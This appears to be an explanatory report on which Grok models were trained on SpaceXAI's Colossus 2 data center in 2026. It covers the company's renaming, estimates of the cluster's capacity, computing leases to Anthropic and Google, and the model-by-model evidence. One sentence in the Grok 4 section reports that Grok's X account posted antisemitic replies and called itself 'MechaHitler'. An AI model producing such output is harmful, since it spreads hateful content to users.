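# Grok models trained on the Colossus 2 cluster in 2026

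## What are Grok, SpaceXAI and Colossus 2?

Grok is the name of both a family of large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, and the chatbot that runs on them. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX, develops them. SpaceXAI operated under the name xAI until July 2026. Colossus 2 is the newer of SpaceXAI's two very large AI data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. In early December 2026, the newest Grok model, Grok 4.8, was in beta testing, and Grok 5 was still unreleased.

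Tracing a particular Grok model to Colossus 2 takes care because, in the same few months, the company changed owners and names, took on a partner to train models, and leased computing capacity to competitors. "Training" also covers several operations, which may happen in different places.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded xAI in July 2023. He had helped start OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. According to *xAI* (Zou, 2026), paying users of the social network X got access to the first Grok in November 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X, which gave it a stream of posts to train on and a ready audience for the chatbot.

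SpaceX then acquired xAI, effective 2 February 2026; Musk controlled both companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI remained unsettled after the merger. Co-founders were leaving, and in March Musk wrote that the company was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

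xAI became SpaceXAI in stages. On 6 May 2026 Musk posted that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, as Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026) reported. The company's X account adopted the new name on 6 July. A European Union disclosure form dated 8 July still lists the provider as xAI LLC, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), first issued on 14 July, describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of xAI LLC. By 12 August the updated EU form, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), lists the provider as "SpacexAI LLC" and gives the old name in a footnote. The legal entity therefore changed its name rather than dissolving, and papers from that summer under either name come from the same developer.

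SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. The company raised about $75 billion by selling more than 555 million shares at $135 each, which WAMC's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) called a record. The listing required a prospectus, which is useful for studying Grok. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before trading began, describes the data centers in more detail than xAI had to give as a private company.

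The partner was Cursor, a popular coding assistant made by the San Francisco startup Anysphere. In April 2026 SpaceX said that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to "work together" with it, as WTOP (2026) reported. SpaceX announced on 16 June that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion, and the deal took effect on 14 August. In a June statement carried by The National (2026), SpaceX said it had been training a model with Cursor for the past few months. The two companies were still under separate ownership when Grok 4.5, which both had worked on, came out on 8 July, although Axios' *Scoop* treated the acquisition as already done.

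SpaceX had the processors that Cursor lacked, and Cursor gave SpaceX records of how programmers work and a direct route to them as customers. The purchase also led OpenAI to give notice, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service.

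### What a training cluster does, and how the two sites differ

An AI training cluster is a large set of processors wired together to work on a single job. The processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

The wiring between chips affects how fast a model trains. A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers spread it over many. One such group of chips would take far too long to process all the training text, so engineers run many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different part of the text. After every step, the copies combine their results so that they all start the next step from the same state. This happens many thousands of times in a run, and expensive chips sit idle whenever the network is slow. Short cables and fast switches reduce the waiting, which is the main reason to put the processors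 in one place.

SpaceX similarly argues in its prospectus that tight integration across a whole cluster makes training more efficient and more stable. The company is promoting its own asset, and a single site is more an advantage than a necessity. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) single out Google as especially skilled at training across several data centers.

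Colossus 1, which writers before 2026 usually called just Colossus, occupies a former factory on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis. The company brought its first cluster online in 122 days. According to SemiAnalysis, by September 2025 Colossus 1 held roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 processors and about 30,000 newer GB200s, and drew around 300 megawatts.

Colossus 2 began on 7 March 2025, when xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse elsewhere in Memphis. The company says its first cluster there took 91 days. Because of strong local opposition to gas turbines in Memphis, xAI bought a former power plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran lines from there. SpaceX defines Colossus II as data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, which form part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". A gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is more than three times what Colossus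 1 drew in 2025. The hardware is newer than Colossus 1's and includes the GB300, the successor to the GB200.

In May 2026, the AI developer Anthropic signed an agreement to use Colossus 1. This makes Colossus 2 the likely site of Grok training from then on, but it does not prove that Grok was trained there.

### How a model is made

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are numbers that determine how it predicts the next token from those it has read. Training adjusts these numbers.

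Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and is then shown the actual one. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 20%. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. The training software calculates which direction to move each parameter to make "Paris" more likely, and shifts them all slightly. If the probability rose to 25%, the error would fall to 1.39. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and facts but has had little training in being useful. On the European form, SpaceXAI ticked the highest box for the amount of text data used for Grok 4.5, more than 10 trillion tokens.

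The model card next lists "targeted midtraining", which usually means continuing the same prediction exercise on a narrower, better chosen mix of data. A footnote mentions that Grok 4.5 also had "supplemental training" on anonymized Cursor workflow data to improve its coding and its ability to carry out tasks on its own. The card doesn't specify when in the sequence this training happened.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples that each pair a request with a good response. It still predicts tokens, but now it imitates the answers its developers want.

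In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often many times, without an example answer to copy. A grader scores the attempts, and the software changes the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, the grade can simply be whether the repaired code passes its tests. SpaceXAI used "human and synthetic reward signals" for Grok 4.5, meaning scores from people and scores that software generates. The attempts can run on separate groups of machines that exchange data less often, so this stage depends less on one tightly linked cluster than pretraining does.

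Developers do not repeat the whole sequence for every release. Grok 4.6 is a further fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, but Cursor says the two companies started Grok 4.7 from a new, larger base model. A statement that some Grok version "trained at Colossus 2" could therefore be true only of its last few weeks of refinement, not of its base model.

The size of a training run depends on the number of parameters active for each token and the number of training tokens. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which part of the model processes every token and the rest is divided into specialized blocks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. For example, a toy model with 10 shared parameters and eight experts of 10 parameters each has 90 parameters in total. If each token passes through two experts, only 30 parameters are active for that token.

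Training computation is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter costs about six of them per token: one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more to work out the correction. In symbols:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training the toy model on 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 30 × 1,000, or 180,000 FLOP. A model that used all 90 parameters on every token would need 540,000. A total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to training compute unless the active share is also given. With 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule works best for pretraining, because reinforcement learning also requires compute to generate the model's attempts.

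### Grok before 2026

The Grok models of 2025 date from the Colossus 1 period. xAI released Grok-1 in 2023, Grok-2 in August 2024 and Grok 3 in February 2025. Grok 3 is the first version that Zou ties to the company's own cluster, and it reportedly took ten times more computation than any earlier leading model.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025. *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* (Glover, 2025) reports that Grok 3 had centered on next-token prediction and step-by-step reasoning, while for Grok 4 xAI ran reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, using the 200,000 GPUs then in Colossus. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, was the first model to reach 50% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Musk called Grok 4 "better than Ph.D. level" in everything. Glover was less impressed, noting that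 xAI had compared it with only three rival models and that it ranked behind several competitors on LMArena, an independent leaderboard based on users' preferences. The launch came days after Grok's account on X had posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

Grok 4 Fast, released in September 2025, was a cheaper model derived from Grok 4 that used 40% fewer reasoning tokens on average. Grok 4.1, released in November, took first place on LMArena's text leaderboard. It was probably trained on Colossus 1. This is inferred from a September forecast by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who did not expect Colossus 2 to be fully training large models until early 2026. Although all of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, they made Grok a serious competitor at the start of the year, when a much bigger cluster was on the way.

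### Three kinds of evidence

Documents from the company and its regulators are the strongest evidence, though some are stronger than others. SpaceX is legally liable for false statements in its prospectus, but much of the text is opinion, such as the description of "what we believe to be" the largest training clusters on Earth. The European form is mandatory, but developers report data sizes on it only in very wide ranges, and it has no field for where training took place. Developers choose what to include in model cards, and the account of training in the Grok 4.5 card doesn't name a data center.

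Musk's posts on X are quicker and often more specific, and they are the only source for some facts, but nobody audits them. His May announcement about xAI is typical. It came two months before the event and gave the right new name, but it was wrong about a company dissolving. His reports of things already finished deserve more trust than his predictions. News coverage of Grok mostly relays these posts or the company's statements, so two articles that agree may rely on the same source.

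Outside estimates start from things the company cannot easily hide, such as cooling equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers in images of Colossus 2 from 22 August 2025. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200 processors. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a count of installed processors because, as the analysts note, chips can arrive months after the cooling does. Chiller counts also cannot distinguish a Grok run from a tenant's job.

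## How large was Colossus 2 during 2026, and how much of it was available for Grok?

By late August 2025, Colossus 2 had cooling for roughly 200 megawatts of computers. In January 2026 Musk said the site was operating as a gigawatt training cluster, but the best outside estimate for that month is about a quarter of a gigawatt.

That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated record of the site by a research organization that tracks AI computing. IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, leaving out cooling and other overhead. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, the older chip that makes up much of Colossus 1. As of 12 August 2026, the estimates ran as follows:

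| Date | Processors at the site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| 13 January 2026 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| 15 June 2026 | at least 440,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| 25 February 2027 (projection) | no count | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | $58.0 billion |

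### The gigawatt claim

By this estimate, computing capacity at Colossus 2 did not grow between October and January, although builders added equipment outdoors. By 13 January, an array of large cooling fans beside the building looked almost complete, and work seemed to have started on two more arrays.

Epoch AI may have dated the next batch of processors too late. SpaceX says in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, that it brought a second cluster online at Colossus 2 in 64 days, but it gives no start date. If the 64 days began on 19 October, when the first cluster appeared to be finished, they ended on 22 December. Colossus 2 would then have had about 490 megawatts in January instead of 239. Adding all of Colossus 1, at around 300 megawatts, would bring the total to only about 790.

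SpaceX's own accounts don't support the January claim either. The company reports a "Nameplate Compute Draw" of 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined on 31 March 2026, ten weeks after that claim. SpaceX is legally answerable for this figure, which it calculates by multiplying the number of GPUs installed by the power each one draws. It warns that this is not actual consumption.

The claim is defensible under SpaceX's own definition of "gigawatt-scale". Its glossary applies the term to facilities "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more", so a half-built site can qualify. But Grok can't be trained on capacity that isn't yet operating, so 239 megawatts is the better figure for what it could run on in January, with 490 megawatts as an upper limit.

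Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power in June. Including cooling, the whole site would probably have drawn about a gigawatt if every processor had been working.

### How good are the estimates?

Epoch AI starts with a site's cooling equipment, which limits how much computing the site can run because nearly all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat. The analysts identify chillers and fan arrays in satellite and drone images and work out how much heat they can remove. They then compare the result with the power that the gas turbines could supply and match both to hardware that the company has disclosed.

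Most of the disclosure about Colossus 2 is in SpaceX's stock-market filing. It lists about 110,000 GB200 processors drawing 210 megawatts, and the 110,000 GB300s of the 64-day cluster, drawing 220 megawatts. SpaceX expected the "next phase of expansion" to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts. SpaceX calls the power in these figures compute power, which Epoch AI takes to mean the power for the GPU servers alone. Epoch AI's own IT power figures are about 14% higher at each step, presumably to allow for networking and storage.

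The filing supplies the number of processors, and the images supply the dates and a check on whether that number is physically possible, so the two are not independent measurements. They fit well for January and April. The evidence for June is weaker, because on 1 June SpaceX still described the next 220,000 processors as a future addition. Epoch AI concluded that they were in place by 15 June because it saw enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generation for about 900 megawatts, both below its own headline figure of 946 megawatts. Either the site could not quite run everything at once, or the estimates carry an error of around 10%, which would be unsurprising for a method that relies on counting fans in satellite images.

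The dates are also imprecise, because they are the dates when photographs were taken, and the record relies on only five high-resolution satellite images. The 110,000 GB300s could have started running on any day between mid-January and early April, or earlier if the 64 days began in October.

SpaceX's half-year results settle some of the doubt about June. The company ended the second quarter with 1.4 gigawatts of compute capacity, according to an August earnings report in Fortune (2026). That is 0.4 gigawatts more than at the end of March, almost exactly what the additional 220,000 GB300s should draw. The total includes Colossus 1, so it overstates the size of Colossus 2. The same is true of the 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 processors that Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, attributes to Epoch AI. Subtracting Epoch's numbers for Colossus 2 from those figures leaves about 344 megawatts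 and 230,000 processors, which is a good match for Colossus 1.

### The autumn expansion

In late September, Musk said that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news report. The total of 550,000 processors is 110,000 more than Epoch AI's June estimate implies.

The two numbers are compatible because they are three months apart and differ by one increment of the site's growth. Jin (2026), in *В крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска*, reports that SpaceXAI can add 110,000 processors at a time. Epoch AI rates each chip at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, so Musk's count comes to roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That many chips would need about 1.17 gigawatts of IT power, well above what the cooling visible in June could support, so if the count is right, SpaceXAI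 must have installed a lot of equipment over the summer. Epoch AI's August timeline has no step between June 2026 and February 2027, and nobody outside the company has confirmed Musk's figure.

He also announced 660,000 more GB300s in three batches of 220,000, scheduled for that same weekend, the end of November and by the end of December. 凤凰网 is inconsistent on whether the 660,000 are additional or a year-end total. Two other headlines suggest more clearly that they are additional. *660.000 neue GPUs bis Jahresende* (Gerke) refers to new GPUs, and *IA : Elon Musk l'annonce, le supercalculateur Colossus 2 devrait doubler* (Rahmoune, 2026) refers to a doubling. All three reports relay the same statement by Musk.

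On that reading, Colossus 2 would finish the year with 1.21 million processors. They would need around 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, at the roughly 2.1 kilowatts per additional GB300 that Epoch AI's figures imply. Epoch AI projects only 1.53 gigawatts for February 2027, and reaching that would require mobile coolers, because it expects fixed cooling to support about 1.39 gigawatts.

New buildings may account for part of the gap. In August, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026) described a newly photographed complex called Minihard, smaller than the earlier ones, that was still to receive 220,000 GB300s. Musk promised a batch of the same size for the September weekend, but no firm evidence links it to Minihard. Musk then named two further sites, Gun Range and Spam, both in Southaven, Mississippi. *Spam и Gun Range* (ServerNews, 2026) reported on 3 November that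 SpaceXAI planned to add them by the end of the year. Epoch AI's August projection covers three buildings and probably neither of these sites.

It is unclear how much of this had arrived by early December. The November report still describes Gun Range and Spam as future additions, so the last batches were probably not running early. *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (Focal News, 1 December 2026) reported that the site had connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power supplier, adding nearly a gigawatt of demand. This confirms that Colossus 2 uses a very large amount of electricity, but it is poor evidence of new processors, because grid power can replace the output of the gas turbines as well as add to it.

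Optical links and network equipment, which Jin names as the main limit on adding processors, may have been a tighter constraint than electricity. Until a count based on images or a company filing appears, 550,000 processors is the most anyone can reasonably assume for the autumn. The larger totals are still plans, as is Musk's company-wide target of up to 10 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027, reported in Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026).

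### Who else uses the site

No outside company is known to have rented processors at Colossus 2 before May 2026. The first agreement with Anthropic did not cover Colossus 2. Anthropic was to get all of Colossus 1 (more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs), while xAI continued working at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Two weeks later SpaceX's filing showed that the deal was bigger. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the filing as saying that the agreements give Anthropic capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee while capacity increased during May and June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so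 SpaceXAI could take the processors back.

The figure that circulates for the Anthropic deal is 325,000 processors. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), this covers multiple "Colossus data centers", and most of the chips are at Colossus 1. In *SpaceX*, the analyst robonomics calculates that if Anthropic has all 230,000 processors at Colossus 1, about 95,000 must be at Colossus 2. Using the original announcement's figure of "over 220,000" for Colossus 1 gives up to 105,000 at Colossus 2.

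Other reports suggest that these were GB200s. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* says the expansion included GB200 hardware at Colossus 2. A forum thread titled *SpaceX S-1* quotes an Anthropic co-founder as writing that the company would be "scaling up on GB200 capacity in Colossus 2 throughout June". The site has 110,000 GB200s in all. If both the subtraction and the quotation are right, Anthropic took over nearly all of the original cluster, and Grok kept the newer GB300s.

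Google's lease is harder to tie to a particular site. The Next Web, citing a regulatory filing, reported that it covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Google wanted them as temporary capacity for its business customers. Deliveries were to build up through September at a reduced fee, and Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* adds that Google could terminate the lease if SpaceX had not supplied all the GPUs by 30 September.

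Google's processors are more likely to be in Colossus 2 than in Colossus 1, though the evidence is circumstantial. Saleem, a technology writer, places them in Colossus 1, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic already having that entire site. Google also pays about $8,400 a month for each processor, more than twice the roughly $3,800 that Anthropic pays on average for a mix of old and new ones. A customer paying that much would expect recent chips, and Colossus 1 has only about 30,000 GB200s among its older hardware. In addition, Musk's September count was 110,000 processors above the June estimate, and SpaceX's deadline for delivering 110,000 to Google was approaching at the time.

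At least one smaller tenant, the AI startup Reflection, has been renting GB300s at Colossus 2 since July for $150 million a month, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, according to Saleem in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*. The number of processors is not public. The fee would pay for about 18,000 at Google's price, or about 39,000 at Anthropic's average. The lower figure is more plausible because GB300s are the newest chips on the site.

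SpaceX's AI revenue suggests that the leases did start. It rose from $2.6 billion in the second quarter to $7.6 billion in the third. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the increase to computing leases, Cursor and Grok. Three months of Anthropic's full fee would be $3.75 billion, about half of the third-quarter revenue.

Epoch AI lists Cursor as a user of Colossus 2 alongside Anthropic and SpaceXAI, but part of Cursor's work there was training models jointly with SpaceXAI, and SpaceX has owned Cursor since August. No separate figure exists for Cursor's own products. It makes more sense to include Cursor's share in Grok's part of the site than to subtract a guess.

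### What was left for Grok

These numbers give a rough range. For each period, the low end is based on the largest plausible leases and the high end on the smallest. For October, the low end also excludes Musk's September count and places all of Google's processors at Colossus 2, while the high end uses the count and places Google's processors elsewhere.

| Period in 2026 | Processors at the site | Leased to others | Left for SpaceXAI and Cursor | Same in H100-equivalents |
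|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 110,000 | none known | 110,000 | 280,000 |
| April | 220,000 | none known | 220,000 | 560,000 |
| July | 440,000 | 113,000–144,000 | 296,000–327,000 | 750,000–830,000 |
| October | 440,000–550,000 | 113,000–254,000 | 186,000–437,000 | 470,000–1,100,000 |

If Musk's September count was right and Google is at Colossus 2, which seems most likely, the October remainder is about 300,000 processors, about the same as in July. That would mean SpaceXAI leased out about as many processors over the summer as it added. Each further batch of 220,000 GB300s that came online on schedule would add that many to the October figures, unless SpaceX had already promised the chips to someone else.

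At Colossus 2 alone, even the lowest October figure is well above January's. But in January xAI also had the roughly 230,000 processors at Colossus 1, which later went to Anthropic. Across both sites it had about 340,000 processors in January, compared with about 300,000 in the likeliest October case and 186,000 in the lowest. Most of the Colossus 1 processors are H100s and H200s, which are slower than the newer chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, xAI had about 550,000 in January, compared with about 750,000 in the likeliest October case and 470,000 in the lowest. Grok therefore probably had more computing power in October than in January, on fewer processors, but the leases may have left it with less. These figures don't show whether the models would have been better or earlier without the tenants, because a lab with idle processors can still lack good data or working software.

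Not all of the remaining capacity was for training. According to SpaceX, about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features in the first quarter, and the company's image and video generator, Imagine, produced around 10 billion images and over 2 billion videos a month. Any of this work running on Colossus 1 had to move once Anthropic had all of that cluster. Much of it probably moved to Colossus 2. Some may have gone to outside providers. The filing lists cloud computing among the main costs behind the AI division's growing losses, which suggests that SpaceX was renting capacity while it prepared to lease out its own.

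SpaceX has not disclosed how it divides Colossus 2 between training new models and answering users, what share of the processors is busy at any moment, or the largest number that has worked together on a single Grok run. That last figure matters most for pretraining, because if 300,000 processors are split among several experiments, a video generator and a chatbot, far fewer are available for any one training run. The company said in its June filing that Colossus 2 was training its next models, including Grok 5, but did not give the number of processors used for any of them.

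## Which Grok models can be traced to Colossus 2?

Grok 5, which SpaceXAI had not released by early December 2026, has the best documented link to Colossus 2. Grok 4.5 and the versions after it were very probably trained there too, but that conclusion is inferred from hardware, dates and model sizes. There is almost no evidence of where Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, the models people were using in the spring, were trained.

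In the table, "documented" means that SpaceX or SpaceXAI names the site in a formal document, and "stated by Musk" means that he named it in a post. "Inferred" means that a model's hardware or timing points to Colossus 2, and "absent" means that there is no evidence of any of these kinds. Sizes are total parameters, in trillions (T).

| Model | Release in 2026 | Size | Evidence for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
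| Grok 4.20 | in use by 11 April | about 0.5T | absent |
| Grok 4.3 | beta on 17 April | about 0.5T | absent |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 1.5T | inferred, strong |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 6 or 7 August | — | stated by Musk, if this is his "Imagine V2" |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 1.5T | inferred, mostly through Grok 4.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | reportedly 2.1T | inferred from timing |
| Grok 4.8 | in beta in early December | — | inferred from timing |
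| Grok 5 | unreleased | 10T in the spring plan | documented, for a run in May and June |

### The seven models of April

On 8 April 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. Three days later the blogger alby13 (2026) listed the models in *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models*. They were Imagine V2, which generates images and video, and six Grok models: two variants with 1T parameters, two with 1.5T, one with 6T and one with 10T.

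Musk was describing work already under way, but "training" can mean anything from a full pretraining run to a short trial. Colossus 2 had about 220,000 processors that month, an average of about 31,000 per model, and a 10T model would need much more than an equal share. Musk estimated that pretraining the 10T model would take about two months.

The post gave sizes but no version numbers, which come from a roadmap Musk published in the same period. According to BestHub's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models*, Grok 4.3 had 0.5T parameters, Grok 4.4 would follow in early May with 1T, and Grok 4.5 would arrive three weeks later with 1.5T. BestHub republishes condensed versions of other people's articles, and this one credits Colossus 2 with 550,000 processors, more than twice the best outside estimate for April. The article is usable for a schedule Musk announced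 publicly, but not for hardware figures. MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026), first published on 1 May, also lists Grok 4.4 at 1T, and lists Grok 5 at 10T.

The 1T models were apparently never released to the public. SpaceX's amended prospectus from early June still lists Grok 4.3, released in April, as the latest model, and the next release was Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's later chart of its own models' results on a test of office work includes Grok 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6, but no 4.4. The company may have used the 1T versions only as trials for the larger ones. A simpler explanation is that they ran late. Musk said in late May that a 1.5T model had finished training, and by then there was little reason to launch a smaller one first.

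One of the two 1.5T variants almost certainly became Grok 4.5. What happened to the other is unclear, though SpaceXAI may have kept the better of the two. Bloggers expected the 6T and 10T models to become versions of Grok 5, which was still unreleased in December.

Imagine V2 probably became Grok Imagine Image 2.0, at least in part. The Next Web's *Grok’s image tools get a professional upgrade* describes a model that generates and edits pictures, and says SpaceXAI released it on a Thursday, which would be 6 August. tbreak's *Grok Imagine 2.0*, written for readers in the United Arab Emirates, gives the date as 7 August. The version number matches, and a four-month gap between training and release is plausible. But alby13 described Imagine V2 as a system for both images and video, and the August release handles only images. The released model could be one half of the April project or a separate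 model with a similar name.

### Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3

The Grok chatbot ran on Grok 4.20 when Musk posted his list. He said the model had about 0.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a tenth as many as Claude Opus. Those comparisons rely on his guesses about the size of Anthropic's models.

Basenor's *Grok Gets Major Upgrades* (2026), an article on a site for Tesla owners, lists Grok 4.20 as the flagship on 1 May and Grok 4.3 as the version that xAI recommended to most developers. The two were the same size and probably shared a base model. According to BestHub's *Inside Grok-5 and MiniMax-M3*, all of Grok's public traffic in late May ran on a single 0.5T model that xAI called V8-Small.

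xAI could have trained that base at either site. The first cluster at Colossus 2 seems to have been ready in October 2025, and Colossus 1 did not go to Anthropic until May 2026. Grok 4.3 offers one small clue. Its beta began nine days after Musk's list, yet the list contains no 0.5T model. If the list was complete, xAI had either finished training Grok 4.3 by 8 April or was doing the last of the work somewhere else.

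SpaceX's prospectus is also weak evidence that Colossus 2 did not produce Grok 4.3. In a passage promoting what Colossus 2 is doing for SpaceX's "next" models, the company does not claim that the site had already produced Grok 4.3, though it had every reason to say so if that were true. The omission doesn't rule out a few weeks of refinement there.

### The post of 18 May

On 18 May, Musk wrote, "Try it out! (Partially trained on Colossus 2)". Basenor took this for the announcement of a new Grok release, so its readers would conclude that Musk had linked a finished Grok model to Colossus 2.

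Musk was in fact recommending Composer 2.5, a programming model from Cursor. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that he made the comment while reposting Cursor's launch announcement. BestHub quotes the comment slightly differently ("Give it a try!"), most likely because the article is a translation. No new Grok model came out that day, since SpaceX still listed Grok 4.3 as its latest in June, and Basenor could not give a version number for the supposed release. Musk also posted about a Grok "agent mode" that day, which may have added to the confusion.

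Composer 2.5 is based on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so it isn't a Grok model. Moonshot therefore did the pretraining and Cursor trained the model further, which alone would explain the word "partially".

Cursor may also have divided its share of the work between Memphis sites. Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026) cites an April Business Insider report that xAI would supply the chips for Composer 2.5 from its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, a description that fits Colossus 1. Cursor's own announcement of the partnership mentioned only "xAI's Colossus infrastructure", which could mean either site.

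So the post does not link any version of Grok to Colossus 2. It does show that the cluster was being used to refine models for products by mid-May, which adds to Musk's April list because that list named only unfinished projects.

The part of the Composer announcement that matters more for Grok is that Cursor was already training a much larger model "from scratch" with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times as much computation. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* places that training on the Colossus 2 cluster.

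### Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. The company wrote in *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) that it had trained the model "across tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs" and "alongside Cursor", but did not say where the training took place.

The first link to Colossus 2 is model size. On 8 April Musk had two 1.5T models in training there. Training on a 1.5T model called V9-Medium finished in late May, according to a Musk post reported by BestHub. The company had added a large amount of Cursor's programming data in a supplementary stage, and Musk expected a public release in two to three weeks. Grok 4.5 came out about six weeks later, with 1.5T parameters and Cursor as a partner. SpaceXAI indirectly confirmed the size in August, when it described Grok 4.6 as an extension of Grok 4.5 and the latest in a "1.5T-scale model family".

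The chips are separate evidence that Grok 4.5 was trained at Colossus 2, and the dates are consistent with this. The 110,000 GB300s in the site's second cluster were in place by 6 April at the latest, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Grok 4.6's pretraining data. Because Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5, the two should share that cutoff, so the main run would have ended after January and before Musk's post in late May. SpaceXAI also used Grok 4.3, a model from April, to generate some of Grok 4.5's training data, according to its European disclosure form, so the work continued into the spring, when the GB300 cluster was running.

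Colossus 1 probably did not have GB300s in the necessary numbers. Outside estimates put the site at about 230,000 processors both in September 2025, when none of them were GB300s, and in June 2026, which leaves little room for tens of thousands of new ones. An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News also mentioned GB300s only at Colossus 2, though this is weak evidence. SpaceX's prospectus lists GB300s in its account of Colossus 2 and describes the first cluster at Colossus 1 as consisting of H100s.

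Rented machines are harder to rule out, because some of the cloud computing that SpaceX's AI division was paying for could have run on GB300s. However, SpaceX's prospectus lists "full ownership of training infrastructure" among Grok's advantages. The claim is promotional, but it would be strange for SpaceX to make it while training its next big model in somebody else's data center. The company would also have had little reason to rent tens of thousands of the newest chips while 110,000 of them were in Memphis. It more likely used the rented computing to answer users or run smaller jobs.

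The agreement with Anthropic further narrows where the later stages of Grok 4.5's training could have run, because Anthropic was taking over all of Colossus 1 during May and June, as SpaceXAI was finishing the model.

### Was Grok 4.5 the model Cursor described?

The case that Grok 4.5 was trained on Colossus 2 is even stronger if it is the model that Cursor was training from scratch with SpaceX and xAI in May, because one of its two developers would then have said before release that it was being trained there. Grok 4.5 partly fits the description of that model. At a conference in June, Cursor presented a model of about 1.5T parameters, and BestHub's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* reports that its pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs. Grok 4.5, which has the same size and the same two developers, came out about three weeks later.

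Two details don't fit so well. Musk said in May that Cursor's data was added to V9-Medium in a supplementary stage, which sounds more like an xAI model that Cursor contributed to late than a joint project from the first day. Also, most people wouldn't describe "more than 100,000 GPUs" as "tens of thousands".

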